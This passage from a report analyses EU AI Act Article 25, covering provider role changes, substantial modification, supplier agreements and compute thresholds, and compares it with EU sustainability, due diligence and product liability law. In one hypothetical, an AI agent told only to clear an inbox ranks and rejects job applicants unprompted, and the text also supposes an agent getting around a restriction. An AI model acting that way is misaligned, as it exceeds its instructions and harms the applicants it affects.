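A hosting or labelling company may still need a written agreement with the Dutch firm if the tool uses the company's services, because another part of Article 25 covers suppliers. In 2026 the European Union added a fine for breaching that rule, but the new entry refers to "providers and operators". It is doubtful whether this includes a company that only labels data.

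*People affected by the output*, such as the job applicant, are within the Act's scope but are not operators. They have rights instead of duties. The retailer must tell the applicant that it uses the tool. If it rejects her on the basis of the ranking and she believes this has harmed her fundamental rights, she can ask it to explain the tool's part in the decision and the main elements of that decision. Only the retailer has to give her this explanation, although the Dutch firm and the model maker probably know more about how the ranking works. She can also complain to the market surveillance authority, but to get compensation she would have to rely on other laws, such as those on discrimination or data protection.

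## The legal text applied to cases: when a role changes and what information must pass

A company can acquire a provider's duties for an AI system that somebody else built and sold. Article 25 lists the events that cause this and the information the companies involved must give one another. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a page on the European Commission's help site, has the wording as amended in July 2026. The article will apply to the CV tool from the same date as the other high-risk duties.

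### Three ways to become the provider

The simplest way to become a provider is rebranding. If the Spanish reseller puts its own name on the Canadian vendor's tool, it becomes the provider even if it changes nothing else. Product law treats own-brand toasters the same way, but the AI Act adds that the rule is "without prejudice to contractual arrangements" that allocate the obligations differently. It is unclear whether such a contract frees the reseller from its duties towards the authorities or only settles which company does the work and pays for it. Product law supports the narrower reading, since a manufacturer can hire others for any task but remains responsible.

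A company also becomes the provider if it makes a *substantial modification* to a high-risk system already on the market and the system remains high-risk. The German retailer could become the provider this way if it altered the CV tool enough.

Finally, a company becomes the provider if it turns a system that was not high-risk into a high-risk one by changing its intended purpose. Schnurr describes a company that licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the chat system a job description, a batch of CVs and a prepared prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons. Using the chat system for recruiting makes the company the provider of a high-risk system, even though it has not altered the chat system technically.

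The Dutch firm's position resembles that of Schnurr's company but differs legally, because the Dutch firm builds on a model rather than a finished system. It is a provider from the start and replaces no earlier one. The US company therefore has only the duties of a supplier and a model maker, not those of a first provider under Article 25. If it sold access to a chat assistant instead, it would also have a first provider's duties, even if the assistant returned nearly the same text as the model.

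When another party becomes the provider, the first provider loses that role only for "that specific AI system". If the retailer modifies its copy of the CV tool, the Dutch firm is no longer the provider of that copy, but it remains the provider of the copies that its other 199 customers use.

### What makes a modification substantial

The definition in Article 3 has two conditions. The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the first conformity assessment, and the change either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system:

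substantial = unforeseen and (affects compliance or alters the purpose)

A substantially modified system counts as a new system and needs a new conformity assessment. The concept comes from product law. Under the Blue Guide, a company need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification does not affect. The Guide also requires that the modification change the type of hazard or raise the level of risk. The AI Act lacks this condition. A modification need only affect the system's compliance, so even one that makes the system fairer might count as substantial.

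When a system continues to learn after sale, changes in its performance are not substantial if the provider set limits on them in advance, assessed them and recorded them in the technical documentation.

Whether a customer becomes the provider therefore depends largely on how broad the first assessment was. Suppose the Dutch firm tests its tool for shortlists of between 10% and 30% of applicants. A retailer that moves from 20% to 25% stays within the assessment. A move to 40% is unforeseen, and it is substantial if it affects compliance, for example by making the tool less accurate for older applicants. If the firm had tested shortlists of up to 50%, the move to 40% could not have made the retailer the provider. Schnurr calls the breadth of the assessment a strategic choice for providers, since a broad one costs more at the start but makes it less likely that a customer will need a new one.

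Small changes can also add up. Suppose the tool shortlists 20% of applicants over 55, and the retailer retrains it every quarter. If each round lowers that share by one percentage point, it will be 12% after two years, although no single round looked substantial. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider periodically checking whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification, but he acknowledges that this would raise companies' costs.

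### What the first provider must hand over

The first provider must cooperate closely with the new one and give it the information, technical access and other help that it needs to comply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) made this more specific. Where relevant, the first provider must now:

- supply technical documentation that is sufficient for assessing compliance;
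- inform the new provider about known limitations and failure modes;
- give it targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

Shortly before this change, Schnurr had criticised the duty because its scope and procedure were undefined. The list settles part of the scope, but it still sets no deadline or price, and it is unclear how much access is "targeted". The documents may also not exist, because the maker of a general-purpose chat system has never had to write the technical documentation for a high-risk system. A duty to make documentation available may not oblige the maker to write any.

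The first provider can avoid the duty to cooperate by clearly stating that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. This exemption applies only to systems that are not already high-risk, so the Dutch firm could not use it against a retailer that modifies the CV tool. Schnurr points out that the Act does not settle where the statement must appear or whether technical safeguards must back it up. If a sentence in the terms of use is enough, makers of general-purpose systems have a strong incentive to include one. A customer that turns the system into a high-risk one anyway still becomes its provider, but has no right to the first provider's help under this rule.

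The first provider may not know that its role has changed. According to Schnurr, a company that modifies a system has no direct duty to inform the original provider. The new provider must register the system in the EU database, so the original provider might find it there. But a company that serves thousands of customers through an API cannot realistically track what each of them has built.

### The written agreement with suppliers

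Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for that system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs in order to comply, based on the generally acknowledged state of the art. The Dutch firm needs such an agreement with the US model maker. It is less clear whether the firm also needs one with the Finnish data centre, which serves the model maker and has no contract with the Dutch firm.

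*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) compares two ways of organising this exchange of information. In a *bilateral* arrangement, the provider of the high-risk system deals separately with every supplier, however remote. In a *sequential* arrangement, each company deals only with its direct suppliers, which collect the necessary information from their own suppliers.

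The difference grows quickly. Suppose 100 companies build high-risk tools on the same general-purpose system, which uses five models, each with four data suppliers of its own. Each company then has 26 suppliers: one for the system, five for the models and 20 for the data.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Agreements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bilateral | 100 × 26 | 2,600 |
| Sequential | 100 + 5 + 20 | 125 |

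The wording of Article 25(4) favours the bilateral arrangement because it mentions only the provider and the third party. Schnurr prefers the sequential one, since a company cannot sign an agreement with a supplier it cannot identify. He finds some support in recital 88, which refers to inputs that the provider itself incorporates into the system.

He would also limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract concerning the high-risk system. Suppliers could rule out high-risk uses, unless they knew of such a use and had accepted it. This would protect companies that never chose to take part in recruitment, but Article 25(4) has no such opt-out. The proposal would also suit large suppliers of models and cloud services, such as Microsoft, one of the contributors to the series. If the Dutch firm bought access to the model through a cloud company, the model maker would owe it nothing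 directly under Article 25(4), and the firm would depend on whatever the cloud company had negotiated.

In Schnurr's reading, the provider can demand from a supplier only the information it needs for a specific duty, and it can ask for more if the supplier's input strongly influences the system's risks. The Dutch firm could therefore ask a lot about the language model that ranks the CVs, but little about software that only displays the results. Schnurr suggests that the supplier could show highly sensitive information to an authority or a trusted third party instead of the provider, but he concedes that Article 25(4) provides no separate legal basis for this.

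No agreement is needed for tools, services, processes and components that a third party publishes under a free and open-source licence. If the Dutch firm uses a free library to extract text from PDF files, it needs no agreement with the volunteers who wrote the library. This exception does not cover general-purpose models, so the firm would need an agreement with the maker of an open model that it downloaded. Yet Article 53 exempts the makers of most such models from giving their customers documentation, so it is unclear what the agreement should contain, or whether accepting the model's standard licence would be enough.

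The AI Office may publish free, voluntary model terms for these contracts. They could help small firms, which often have to accept a large supplier's terms, but the supplier would not have to use them.

Article 25(5) protects intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, but refers only to paragraphs 2 and 3. This may be a drafting error, because paragraph 4 requires information to be handed over and paragraph 3, which concerns product manufacturers, does not. Under Recital 88, suppliers should not have to compromise their trade secrets, and general trade secret law applies in any case. The US company could probably refuse to disclose its source code. Its position is weaker if the Dutch firm asks for error rates by age group, which the company may consider commercially sensitive, because the firm may need them to comply.

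### Whether a breach carries a fine

Since July 2026, Article 99(4) has set a fine for breaches of Article 25(2) and (4). Before then, it covered Article 25 only indirectly, because a company that became the provider by rebranding or modifying a system took on the provider's duties under Article 16, and breaches of those duties already carried a fine. A first provider that withheld information, or a supplier that refused to sign an agreement, faced only whatever penalties national law might provide.

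The new entry, which Eduverse reproduces as point (da), refers to "providers and operators", and the usual maximum applies. It probably covers first providers, even though they are by definition no longer providers of the system in question, because the reference to Article 25(2) would otherwise be pointless. It probably also covers the US company, because the Act's definition of a provider includes makers of general-purpose models.

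Both companies must make the written agreement. If the US company refuses to negotiate, the Dutch firm is also in breach for as long as it uses the model. Both could face a fine, but the authority must take each company's degree of responsibility into account. The Dutch firm should therefore keep a record of its requests for an agreement.

### Documentation for companies that build on a model

The Dutch firm also has rights under the rules on general-purpose models. Article 53(1)(b), in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the model maker to prepare and keep up to date information for companies that intend to build the model into their systems. The information must give these companies a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and enable them to comply with the Act. Annex XII sets the minimum content.

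| What the Dutch firm might want to know | Specifically listed in Annex XII? |
| --- | --- |
| Intended tasks and acceptable uses | Yes |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes |
| Format and maximum size of inputs and outputs | Yes |
| Type and origin of the training data, and how the maker curated it | Yes |
| Error rates for applicants of different ages | No |
| Known security weaknesses | No |
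| Advance notice that a new version will replace the current one | No |
| Logs of what the model did with a particular CV | No |

The items missing from the annex are among the most important for a high-risk system. The firm can argue that it needs them to comply, but the model maker can reply that it wrote one document for all its customers, including those whose systems suggest recipes. Schnurr considers the documentation form in the code of practice for these models a natural starting point, but expects that providers of high-risk systems may need more. They would have to obtain the rest through the written agreement.

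If the US company does not supply the documentation, the Dutch firm can complain to the AI Office under Article 89. The complaint must include a contact at the company, the facts, and an explanation of which provision the firm thinks the company has breached. For a breach of Article 25, the firm could use the general right to complain to a national authority. Neither procedure guarantees that the firm will receive the information in time to launch its product.

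### The one-third rule for modified models

The Act does not settle who is responsible for a general-purpose model that another company has modified, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. In its guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission proposed a numerical test. A company normally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the computation that went into training the original:

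computation for the modification > computation for the original ÷ 3

Suppose the US model has 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and was trained on 5 trillion *tokens* (short pieces of text). By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so training the original model took 6 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10¹² = 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The threshold is 10²⁴.

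If the Dutch firm fine-tunes the model on one million CVs of 1,000 tokens each, it uses 6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁹ = 6 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.06% of the threshold. To reach the threshold in a single pass, it would need about 1.7 billion CVs, nearly four for every person in the EU. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, reports that the Commission expects only a few companies to become providers in this way for now.

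A company that neither knows nor can estimate how much computation the original model took uses a substitute threshold. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* gives this as a third of 10²⁵ operations for the most capable models and a third of 10²³ for others. In the example, the threshold would fall 30-fold, from 10²⁴ to about 3.3 × 10²². A company that used 5 × 10²² operations would then be a provider, though it would not be one if it knew the original figure. Annex XII does not require the model maker to give customers that figure, so withholding it could affect a customer's legal role.

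The new provider is responsible only for its modification. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* gives the example of adding the new data sources and methods to the original maker's documentation.

Computation is easy to measure but is a poor measure of how a model's behaviour has changed. If the Dutch firm fine-tuned the model on records from employers that mostly hired young people, it could introduce an age bias using a tiny fraction of the threshold computation. As the tool's provider, it would still have to look for that bias. The rule is weaker for a company that fine-tunes a model below the threshold and sells only the model. That company has no provider's duties for the model or for the tools that others build on it, though it may need a written agreement with the provider of a high-risk system. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) treats fine-tuners as a separate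 group, along with model providers, integrators and deployers, but the Act has no separate role for them.

If the German retailer modified a model past the threshold but used it only internally, it might still avoid the model maker's duties. Schnurr notes that recital 97 allows this if the internal use is not essential to a product or service for others, does not affect people's rights and does not involve a model with systemic risk. Using the model to select staff would probably fail the condition on people's rights.

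### A hiring tool that takes on promotions and video

In Schnurr's first case, a retailer buys a tool to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department later uses the tool for promotions as well, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings of candidates. Schnurr considers these changes likely to be a substantial modification if the first assessment did not cover them, which would make the retailer the provider.

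This result is fairly clear because promotion is a separate use in Annex III, the vendor never tested the tool on such data, and the video feature is new. If that feature inferred candidates' emotions, the retailer would probably also violate the Act's ban on emotion recognition in the workplace.

Schnurr then considers smaller changes, which are harder to classify.

| Change | Likely result | Reason |
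| --- | --- | --- |
| The retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies | Unclear | The use in Annex III is the same, but the tool now affects more people and jobs |
| The retailer retrains it on the last 12 months of applications | Depends on the first assessment | The data are of the same kind, but results may shift between groups |
| The retailer changes the scoring weights and cut-off in the vendor's settings | Depends on the first assessment | The vendor expected customers to use the settings, but may not have tested every combination |
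| The vendor replaces the underlying model | The vendor stays the provider but may need a new assessment | The new model may change the tool's accuracy considerably |

The US model maker might also replace the model without involving the vendor. Article 25 applies to any "other third-party" that substantially modifies a high-risk system, so on a literal reading the model maker could become the provider of the CV tool. That reading seems unlikely, since the model maker may not know that the tool exists. The Dutch firm can reduce the risk by getting a contractual right to keep using a specific version of the model.

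### Four hospital systems and one update

In the second case, a hospital connects four AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates each patient's risk before surgery. System B uses that estimate to recommend doses of anaesthetic. System C monitors patients for deterioration after surgery and uses tighter alarm limits for those whom A classed as high-risk. System D uses C's results to help allocate beds. Each system has passed its own conformity assessment.

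A's vendor then recalibrates A on newer data, following a plan from its first assessment. This makes A more accurate for elderly patients, but B and C were built for the old scores. Suppose A used to class 200 of every 1,000 patients as high-risk and now classes only 120. The 80 patients no longer in that class now have looser alarm limits in C. If ten of them deteriorate, and C detects 90% of such cases with tight limits but only 70% with loose ones, C misses three patients instead of one.

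No vendor has made a substantial modification. A's vendor planned its change, the other vendors changed nothing, and the hospital kept using the systems. A substantial modification is defined relative to a system's own first assessment, so the definition does not cover a risk that comes from the connection between systems.

One could treat the four systems as a single system and the hospital, which connected them, as its provider. But the hospital probably knows less than the vendors about how each system works. Alternatively, A's vendor could count as a supplier to C's vendor, and their written agreement could then require advance warning of any recalibration. This works only if C's vendor knows whose scores its system receives. The Act also requires providers to monitor their systems after sale, including interactions with other AI systems where relevant. C's vendor might therefore discover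 the problem, but perhaps only after it had affected patients.

### An office assistant that compares candidates

A company licenses a general-purpose assistant for all its employees. HR staff still screen applicants themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it to systematically compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees. Schnurr finds it unclear whether this makes the company the provider of a high-risk system.

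The new use is hard to judge because the assistant never had a specific purpose or a conformity assessment to compare it with. Nobody decided to turn the assistant into a recruitment tool, and its influence on decisions can vary from one recruiter to the next. The Act also exempts some systems that only do preparatory work, but not if they profile people. Summarising one CV may qualify for this exemption, but comparing and rating several candidates probably does not, because it evaluates personal aspects of each candidate.

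Either answer has disadvantages. If occasional use is enough, many companies will become providers because of a few employees' prompts, and will need a quality management system and a conformity assessment for software they bought to write emails. Schnurr thinks this could conflict with the Act's risk-based approach. If only a formal decision counts, a company could avoid the duties by never making that decision, even if its recruiters rely on the assistant every day. A written policy that bans comparisons of candidates would help if the company enforces it.

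### Agents whose purpose emerges from their actions

An AI agent can plan a series of steps and carry them out with other software. Suppose the German retailer gives one access to its email and staff files. If a manager tells it to shortlist applicants for a shop in Cologne, a person has chosen a high-risk purpose, and the case resembles Schnurr's recruiting tool. If the manager only tells it to clear an inbox that happens to contain 60 applications, the agent might rank the applicants and reject most of them without being told to. No person would have chosen that purpose, although the effect on the applicants would be the same.

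For the role to change, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party must modify the system's intended purpose. The agent is not a legal person and cannot be that party. There are three possible answers:

- *The agent's maker* is the provider if its advertising or instructions present recruitment as one of the agent's uses. This is harder to argue if it excluded such uses.
- *The retailer* is the provider because it gave the agent the instruction and the access. This stretches the idea of modifying a purpose, since the retailer did not have recruitment in mind.
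- *Nobody* is the provider of a high-risk system, because nobody changed the purpose. This is closest to the wording, but the applicants could lose protections that depend on the system being high-risk, such as the right to an explanation.

Schnurr considers the rule on new purposes poorly suited to such agents. He wants the AI Office to clarify how to divide responsibility between the agent's provider and the company in whose environment it acts, but does not choose between them. It seems more reasonable to hold the retailer responsible when it has given an agent broad access without restrictions, because it could have prevented the outcome and an authority can check the instructions and permissions. The argument is weaker if the agent got around a restriction.

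Agents also make the rule on written agreements hard to apply. An agent may choose a search engine or another web service only while carrying out a task, so the provider cannot have signed an agreement with the service's operator in advance, and the operator may not know that the service is contributing to a high-risk system. Many such services are free to use but not open-source, so the open-source exception does not cover them. Schnurr's proposal to require a direct contract would usually exclude these services from the rule, even when their results strongly influence the agent's decision.

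The Omnibus did not resolve any of this. It mentions "Agentic AI" in a list of technology codes for the systems a notified body is competent to assess, but the list assigns no duties.

### The promised guidelines

In a 2025 notice reproduced in EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the European Commission promised separate guidelines on responsibilities along the AI value chain and on substantial modification. Interoperable Europe's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act through clear guidance* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Commission planned to develop guidance on a broad range of high-risk questions during the year. In June, Schnurr still described both sets as forthcoming.

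The Commission appears not to have published either set by early December 2026, though it has issued guidelines on other subjects. Draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk came out soon after 7 May, according to the law firm Arthur Cox, and SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* (2026) reported the publication of the transparency guidelines in July.

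The amended Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 25 but sets no deadline for them, whereas guidelines on the overlap with product laws are due by 1 August 2027. Until the Article 25 guidelines are issued, companies can look for analogies in the Blue Guide and in the EU's guidance on medical devices. The medical device guidance has a flowchart and examples of significant and minor software changes, but neither source covers an AI office assistant that gradually becomes part of the hiring process.

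## Comparison with other EU laws that use value chains

EU law on corporate sustainability also uses value chains, but for a different purpose. The AI Act makes a company responsible mainly for what it does itself, such as building, renaming, modifying or using an AI system. Sustainability law also requires a large company to look for harm that other companies in its chain cause, to report on that harm under one set of rules and to act on it under another.

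### The value chain in corporate reporting

The EU's accounting rules require large companies to report publicly each year on how they affect people and the environment, and how sustainability problems affect their finances. EFRAG, the association that drafts the detailed reporting standards for the European Commission, points out in *IG2* that the law behind this duty mentions the value chain without defining it.

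The 2023 standards define a company's value chain as "the full range of activities, resources and relationships" connected with its business model and external environment. EFRAG's *Value chain* reproduces this definition. The chain runs from a product's conception to its disposal and includes the company's staff, suppliers, distributors and customers, as well as the financial, geopolitical and regulatory environment.

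Like Porter's value system, this chain starts from one firm and extends to its suppliers and buyers. However, its definition does not include margins, and the chain continues after the sale. An electronics company that has reduced waste from its own factories must still consider what happens when customers throw its devices away.

EFRAG's *Annex II* (2025), a draft glossary for the reporting standards, also distinguishes the value chain from the supply chain, which the Commission's 2020 report on safety and liability did not do. It defines the supply chain as the activities of companies whose products or services go into the reporting company's own. A customer that only buys the finished product is therefore in the value chain but not in the supply chain.

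A company has to report on its chain only where an impact or risk is *material*, or important enough to matter to readers of the report. EFRAG gives the example of a European clothing company that pays its own employees properly but buys T-shirts from a factory abroad that underpays its workers. The company's report would be misleading if it covered only its own payroll. The company's influence over the factory does not affect whether the low pay is material, but a company with little influence may have to estimate figures it cannot obtain.

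The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), known as Omnibus I, greatly reduced the number of companies that must report. The duty had covered all large companies and many smaller ones listed on a stock exchange, but it now covers only companies with more than 1,000 employees and an annual turnover above €450 million. Under the directive's new "value-chain cap", companies with up to 1,000 employees can refuse requests for reporting information that go beyond a short voluntary standard, even if a contract says otherwise.

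The Commission then shortened the standards themselves. According to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026), EFRAG's draft cut the number of mandatory data points by 61%. EFRAG expected this to save reporting companies €3.7 billion between 2027 and 2031, or €4.7 billion including the effects on the rest of the value chain. The extra €1 billion gives some idea of how much of the reporting cost falls on companies that only answer other companies' questions. According to Linklaters' *EU Commission adopts revised ESRS and voluntary reporting standard* (2026), the Parliament and the Council raised no objection to the new standards by the deadline of 4 September 2026. Companies must use them from the 2027 financial year.

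### The "chain of activities" in due diligence

A company can meet its reporting duty by describing a problem without acting on it. The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive goes further by requiring very large companies to find, prevent and end certain harms to human rights and the environment, including harms that their business partners cause.

The Commission's 2022 proposal for the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive used the term "value chain". *Synopse zur Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CS3D)* (Rothenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) compares the two texts and shows that negotiators had replaced this term with "chains of activities" by January 2024. The new term covers less. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Will the EU turn a blind eye to human rights impacts*, the proposal had applied to the full value chain, but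 some governments strongly opposed downstream duties.

The definition in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760* (2026) treats the two directions differently:

- *Upstream*, it covers what business partners do in connection with the company's goods or services, including design, extraction, manufacture, supply and product development.
- *Downstream*, it covers only the distribution, transport and storage of the company's products, and only when partners do this for the company or on its behalf.

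What customers do with a product is therefore outside the chain of activities. This matters a great deal for AI because much of the harm arises in use. The US model maker would not have to examine how the German retailer treats job applicants, since the retailer is only a customer of a customer. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BHRRC calls for the CSDDD to cover downstream impacts of technology* had asked negotiators to include such cases. The two laws mostly cover different parts of the same chain. Due diligence runs from a company back to its inputs, while most of the AI Act's duties concern the path from a model to its use.

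Omnibus I left the definition unchanged but reduced the number of companies with duties and how much they must investigate. The thresholds for EU companies rose from €450 million to €1.5 billion in turnover and from 1,000 to 5,000 employees. A company now starts with a "scoping exercise", using only reasonably available information to identify the areas where harm is most likely and most severe. It then investigates those areas in depth. If several are equally serious, it may begin with those that involve its direct partners. Omnibus I also removed the duty to adopt a climate transition plan, and the European Union postponed the whole directive to 26 July 2029. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre called the result "a massive rollback" but still regards the directive as a landmark.

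### The approaches side by side

| | Reporting rules | Due diligence directive | AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who has duties | Companies with turnover above €450 million and more than 1,000 employees; some non-EU groups | EU companies with turnover above €1.5 billion and more than 5,000 employees; non-EU companies with more than €1.5 billion of turnover in the EU; some franchisors and licensors | Any company that takes on a listed role, whatever its size |
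| How many tiers the duty reaches | All tiers in both directions, where material | All tiers upstream; downstream only distribution, transport and storage for the company | Mainly the company's own position, plus information from suppliers |
| Which harms count | Effects on people and the environment, and financial risks to the company | Abuses of listed human rights and breaches of listed environmental rules | Mainly risks that AI poses to health, safety and fundamental rights |
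| What triggers action | A material impact, risk or opportunity | A likely or actual harm that the company found or should have found | Supplying, using or modifying a system or model, or a sign that it does not comply |

The AI Act's approach does not necessarily make the law simpler to follow. *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* (Graux, Garstka and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, warns that splitting duties between providers and deployers creates "complex chains of responsibility", which small firms may struggle to navigate.

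Of the three laws, the due diligence directive is closest to research on global value chains, because it takes power into account. What a company must do about a harm depends partly on its ability to influence the partner responsible. It may have to change its own purchasing practices, for example by paying more or allowing more time. In Omnibus I, the European Union justified the higher thresholds partly by saying that the largest companies have "the greatest influence over their value chains". This reasoning is close to the idea of a lead firm, as is the rule on franchising, which can cover a restaurant brand that owns none of its restaurants but makes them all work the same way.

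However, size is only a rough measure of influence. A clothing brand with a turnover of €1 billion may buy a factory's entire output and dictate its prices, yet the directive does not apply to it. A supermarket group with a turnover of €5 billion has duties even for a supplier that hardly needs its business, though it can do less to fulfil them there. The directive also does not measure how companies divide the income from a product, a central question in the economic research.

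The due diligence directive also differs from the AI Act in mostly assuming that the buyer is stronger than the supplier. When a large company obtains contractual assurances from a small one, the terms must be fair, and the large company must pay for any independent verification. Under Article 25(4) of the AI Act, the buyer may be the weaker party, and the Act offers it only voluntary model terms.

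The due diligence directive is also clearer about trade secrets. A business partner may generally keep them, but it cannot claim secrecy to withhold the names of its own business partners or essential information that the company needs to identify harm. The AI Act has no comparable list of what a supplier must disclose despite a claim of secrecy.

### Poorly paid data labellers

Suppose the US model maker pays a firm in Kenya €1.90 per hour of data labelling. The firm's 800 employees earn €1.40 an hour, although a living wage would be €2.00. These figures are invented. If each works 2,000 hours a year, raising their pay to a living wage would cost €960,000 a year, or about 0.005% of the model maker's €20 billion turnover.

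**The AI Act** does not require anyone to raise the workers' pay, because its rules on labelling concern only the quality of the data. Low pay could matter indirectly if rushed labelling made the CV tool less accurate. In that case the Dutch firm, as the tool's provider, would have to deal with the inaccuracy, but the workers' pay would stay at €1.40.

**The reporting rules** could require the model maker to disclose the problem. A non-EU group with more than €450 million of turnover in the EU must publish a sustainability report if it has a large enough subsidiary or branch there. The labellers count as workers in the model maker's value chain even if they have no contract with it, according to the definition reproduced in Open Risk Manual's *Worker in the Value Chain*. The Kenyan firm could use the value-chain cap to refuse to answer detailed questions, since nothing in the cap limits it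 to EU companies. The model maker could then estimate the labellers' wages.

**The due diligence directive** would require action from July 2029, provided that the model maker has more than €1.5 billion of turnover in the EU. The directive's list of human rights includes a living wage for employees and a living income for the self-employed, so the Kenyan firm could not avoid the issue by turning its labellers into freelancers. The model maker would have to take these steps:

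1. It identifies data labelling as an area of risk from available information, such as press reports.
2. It investigates further. It may put questions to a firm of this size only if it cannot reasonably get the answers elsewhere.
3. It draws up a plan with deadlines, seeks assurances from the firm and, where relevant, changes its own prices.
4. If nothing works, it must, as a last resort, stop giving the firm new contracts and suspend the existing one where the law allows. It need not suspend the contract if this would do manifestly more harm, for instance by leaving 800 people without an income.

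The model maker must also compensate the labellers if it and the Kenyan firm both caused the harm, but compensation is voluntary if the Kenyan firm alone caused it. The price is strong evidence that both caused it, because the firm could not pay €2.00 an hour out of €1.90 even if it had no other costs. If the price were €4.00, the model maker could more easily blame its supplier.

The other companies in the example would probably do nothing. The Dutch firm, with a turnover of €10 million, is far too small. The German retailer may be large enough, but it is unclear whether recruitment software is "related" closely enough to selling groceries for its makers to count as part of the retailer's chain of activities. Even if they do, the retailer may first deal with more serious risks, such as child labour on cocoa farms.

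The labellers and their trade union could complain to the model maker or report it to a supervisory authority, which could impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Suing would be harder because Omnibus I removed the EU-wide rule that made companies liable for damage from a failure of due diligence, and left liability to national law. It also removed the requirement for courts to apply these liability rules when another country's law governs the claim, so the labellers might have to rely on Kenyan law.

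### Product liability

People harmed by an AI system must rely on laws other than the AI Act for compensation. One is the 2024 Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026 and which applies to products placed on the market after that date. It makes companies strictly liable for defective products, so an injured person need not show that anyone was careless. It expressly treats software as a product, including software used over the internet.

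A medical example shows who can face a claim. Suppose the Canadian vendor sells a patient-monitoring system that uses the US company's model. The Belgian importer and the Spanish reseller supply it to a German hospital, where it fails to raise an alarm and a patient suffers brain damage.

| Company | Can the patient claim under the directive? |
| --- | --- |
| Canadian vendor | Yes, as the manufacturer |
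| US model maker | Yes, if its model was defective and made the system defective |
| Belgian importer | Yes, because the vendor is outside the EU |
| Vendor's authorised representative | Yes, for the same reason |
| Spanish reseller | Only if the patient cannot identify a liable company in the EU and the reseller fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month |
| German hospital | Only if it substantially modified the system before putting it into service |
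| Kenyan labelling firm | Probably not, because the directive does not treat information as a product |

Each liable company owes the patient the full amount. If the damage is €300,000, the patient can claim all of it from the Belgian importer, even if the importer earned only €5,000 on the sale. The importer can then try to recover the money from the vendor or the model maker. Under the directive, the patient therefore does not have to work out which company in the chain was most at fault, and usually has someone to sue inside the EU.

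The patient still has to prove that the system was defective and caused the injury. A court can order the companies to disclose evidence, and it presumes a defect if they refuse. It also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent that kind of damage. A breach of the AI Act could therefore help the patient win.

Several rules suit software that changes after sale. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) note in *Law at the Speed of AI* that a court must consider a product's ability to keep learning when it decides whether the product was defective. A manufacturer also remains liable for defects that come from updates under its control. The court also considers how other connected products could foreseeably affect the one at issue. Under this last rule, a patient in Schnurr's example of four connected hospital systems could argue that the second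 system was defective because its vendor should have expected changes in the scores that system relied on.

The directive gives the job applicant much less protection. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Discrimination and lost earnings do not create liability by themselves. If the CV tool unfairly rejects a 58-year-old, she generally cannot claim compensation under the directive from any company in the chain, even if the tool is clearly defective.

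### What the withdrawn AI liability proposal would have added

In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. When presenting it, the Commission gave discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment as an example of a case that the new rules would make easier to win. National law would have decided which kinds of damage counted, so the directive could have covered losses that product liability leaves out.

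It would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, without creating a new right to compensation. A court could have ordered the provider or deployer of a high-risk system to disclose evidence, and presumed a breach of duty if that company refused. Once the claimant had established a relevant breach, the court could also have presumed that it caused the system's output, if this was reasonably likely. If the applicant had shown that the Dutch firm failed to check its data for age bias, the firm would have had to disprove the link between that failure and her low ranking. She would still have had to show that the ranking cost her the job.

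In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. The applicant can still sue the retailer under discrimination law. Under EU rules, once she establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the retailer must prove that there was none. These rules are less useful against the Dutch firm or the US model maker, since neither was going to employ her. Data protection law may allow a claim against a company that handled her data unlawfully. For other claims she depends on national rules on fault, which differ, and she may not know what went wrong inside the model.

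Legal scholars disagree about what should fill the gap. In a July 2025 study for the European Parliament, Andrea Bertolini favoured strict liability for high-risk AI, with a single operator responsible to the victim. He was concerned that separate national solutions would fragment the EU market. His approach would spare the applicant from investigating the chain, but legislators would have to decide which company counts as the operator.

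Blycha and colleagues consider it an open question whether companies that deploy AI agents should be strictly liable. They fear that these companies could not manage or insure the risk without better technical means of tracing an agent's actions to a responsible person. They propose a register of agents, so the argument also promotes their own design. But responsibility is hard to trace, especially when agents from several companies act together. Under strict liability, the applicant would not have to prove carelessness, but she would still need to know whose system had rejected her.

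## Typologies and formal models of AI value chains

Since the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, researchers have tried to work out from theory which duties each company in a value chain should have. Some began by classifying the ways companies build AI together. Others looked for a general rule, or used game theory to predict how companies would respond to one.

### Seven ways to build an AI system

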